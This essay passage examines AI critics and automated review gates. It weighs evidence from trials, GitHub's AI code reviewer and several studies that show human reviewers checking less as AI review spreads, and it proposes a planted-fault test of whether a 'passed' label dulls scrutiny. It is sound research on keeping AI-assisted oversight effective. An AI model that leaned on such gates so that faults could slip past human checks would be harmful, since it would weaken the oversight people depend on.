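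Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe a typical review. Papers in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% compared with 30.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

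The trial measures the effect of the critic and its tests together. Nobody received feedback that had failed the tests, so the trial can't show whether withholding it helped. Posting the feedback in a random half of the 829 failed cases would have tested this. The four tests also differed from the gate in the invoice example, because language models ran them and no test checked whether the feedback was correct.

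The critic rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this largely to their instructions, which required the critic to be certain and to quote the paper directly. The evidence requirement may likewise lead a critic to omit real faults, and those faults would not appear among the rejected findings in the gate's records.

GitHub's production experiment on its AI code reviewer has a similar limitation. According to Help Net Security, GitHub compared a single reviewer with several independent runs combined into one review. With the combined review, the share of comments that led to code changes, as judged by an AI model, rose by 8%. Recall rose by 13.6%, and the cost per review fell by 8%. The extra runs gave the system more chances to find faults, and combining them also changed how it selected findings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect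 of the filter.

The recall figure is also hard to interpret, because GitHub measures it in production by how much human review is still needed. If a more convincing AI review makes people check less, they will add fewer comments and measured recall will rise, even if the AI catches no more faults.

GitHub's later results for its review tiers don't isolate the filter's effect either. The Lite tier uses four reviewers and a vote, while the Balanced tier uses three reviewers and a model that checks their findings. Help Net Security reports that GitHub estimated recall at 57% for Lite and 61% for Balanced, with median costs of $0.19 and $1.18 per review. Balanced's higher recall could come from the reviewers, the filter or both. GitHub could separate the two effects by scoring the Balanced reviewers' findings before and after the check.

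### Whether people check less

A gate could reduce false blocks and still weaken oversight if people take "passed" to mean that a change needs no further review. Suppose ten faulty changes pass the gate, as in the invented example, and human reviewers would normally catch six of them. If they check less carefully and catch only three, the number of faults that reach production rises from four to seven. Measurements of the critic and the gate would not show this increase.

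*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed one company as automated review spread. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of that decline was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, while approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

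The study doesn't show that the automated reviewer caused this decline. Its causal estimates concern how much more code developers produced after they started using AI tools. The review figures describe company-wide trends while pull requests per reviewer doubled. Reviewers might have commented less because they trusted the AI review, or because they had twice as much to read. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which would have reduced human review by design.

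The study found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But people only undo a faulty change once they notice the fault, which would take longer if they were checking less.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives a reason to be cautious about company-wide averages. In open-source AI projects, pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive contributors seem to account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code did fall, which suggests that reviewers were paying less attention even when they still reviewed the code.

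*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead follows 400 individuals who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code, covering 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller. The researchers conclude that reviewers had become used to approving agents' work. Reviewers might also have learned which agents and tasks were reliable, in which case some of the lost scrutiny was unnecessary. The study did not examine how people review code after an AI critic has passed it.

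People who spend less time on review don't always find less. Yue and colleagues had ten graduate students review 36 papers, with each paper reviewed once under each of three conditions.

| Help available | Known problems found per paper | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Report from Codex, a general coding agent | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| Report from *FactReview* | 9.4 | 24.8 |

Students with a *FactReview* report found more problems in about a quarter of the time, including the time spent reading the report and checking its evidence. This result is less conclusive for a gate, partly because the researchers built the list of known problems by correcting and extending a list of claims that *FactReview*'s own software had extracted, which may have favoured that system. The averages also don't show whether students still noticed problems that the report had missed, which are the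 cases where relying on the report would do harm.

The way people edited CriticGPT's critiques, with more deletions than additions, fits the same worry, since only an added comment can correct a miss.

A team can test whether a "passed" label makes reviewers less careful by planting faults of kinds that the gate does not cover, such as an invoice that goes to the wrong customer. All the changes should pass the gate, but only a random half should carry the label. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted faults in the labelled half, the label is having this effect. The team could then replace the label with a list of what the gate checked and run the test again.
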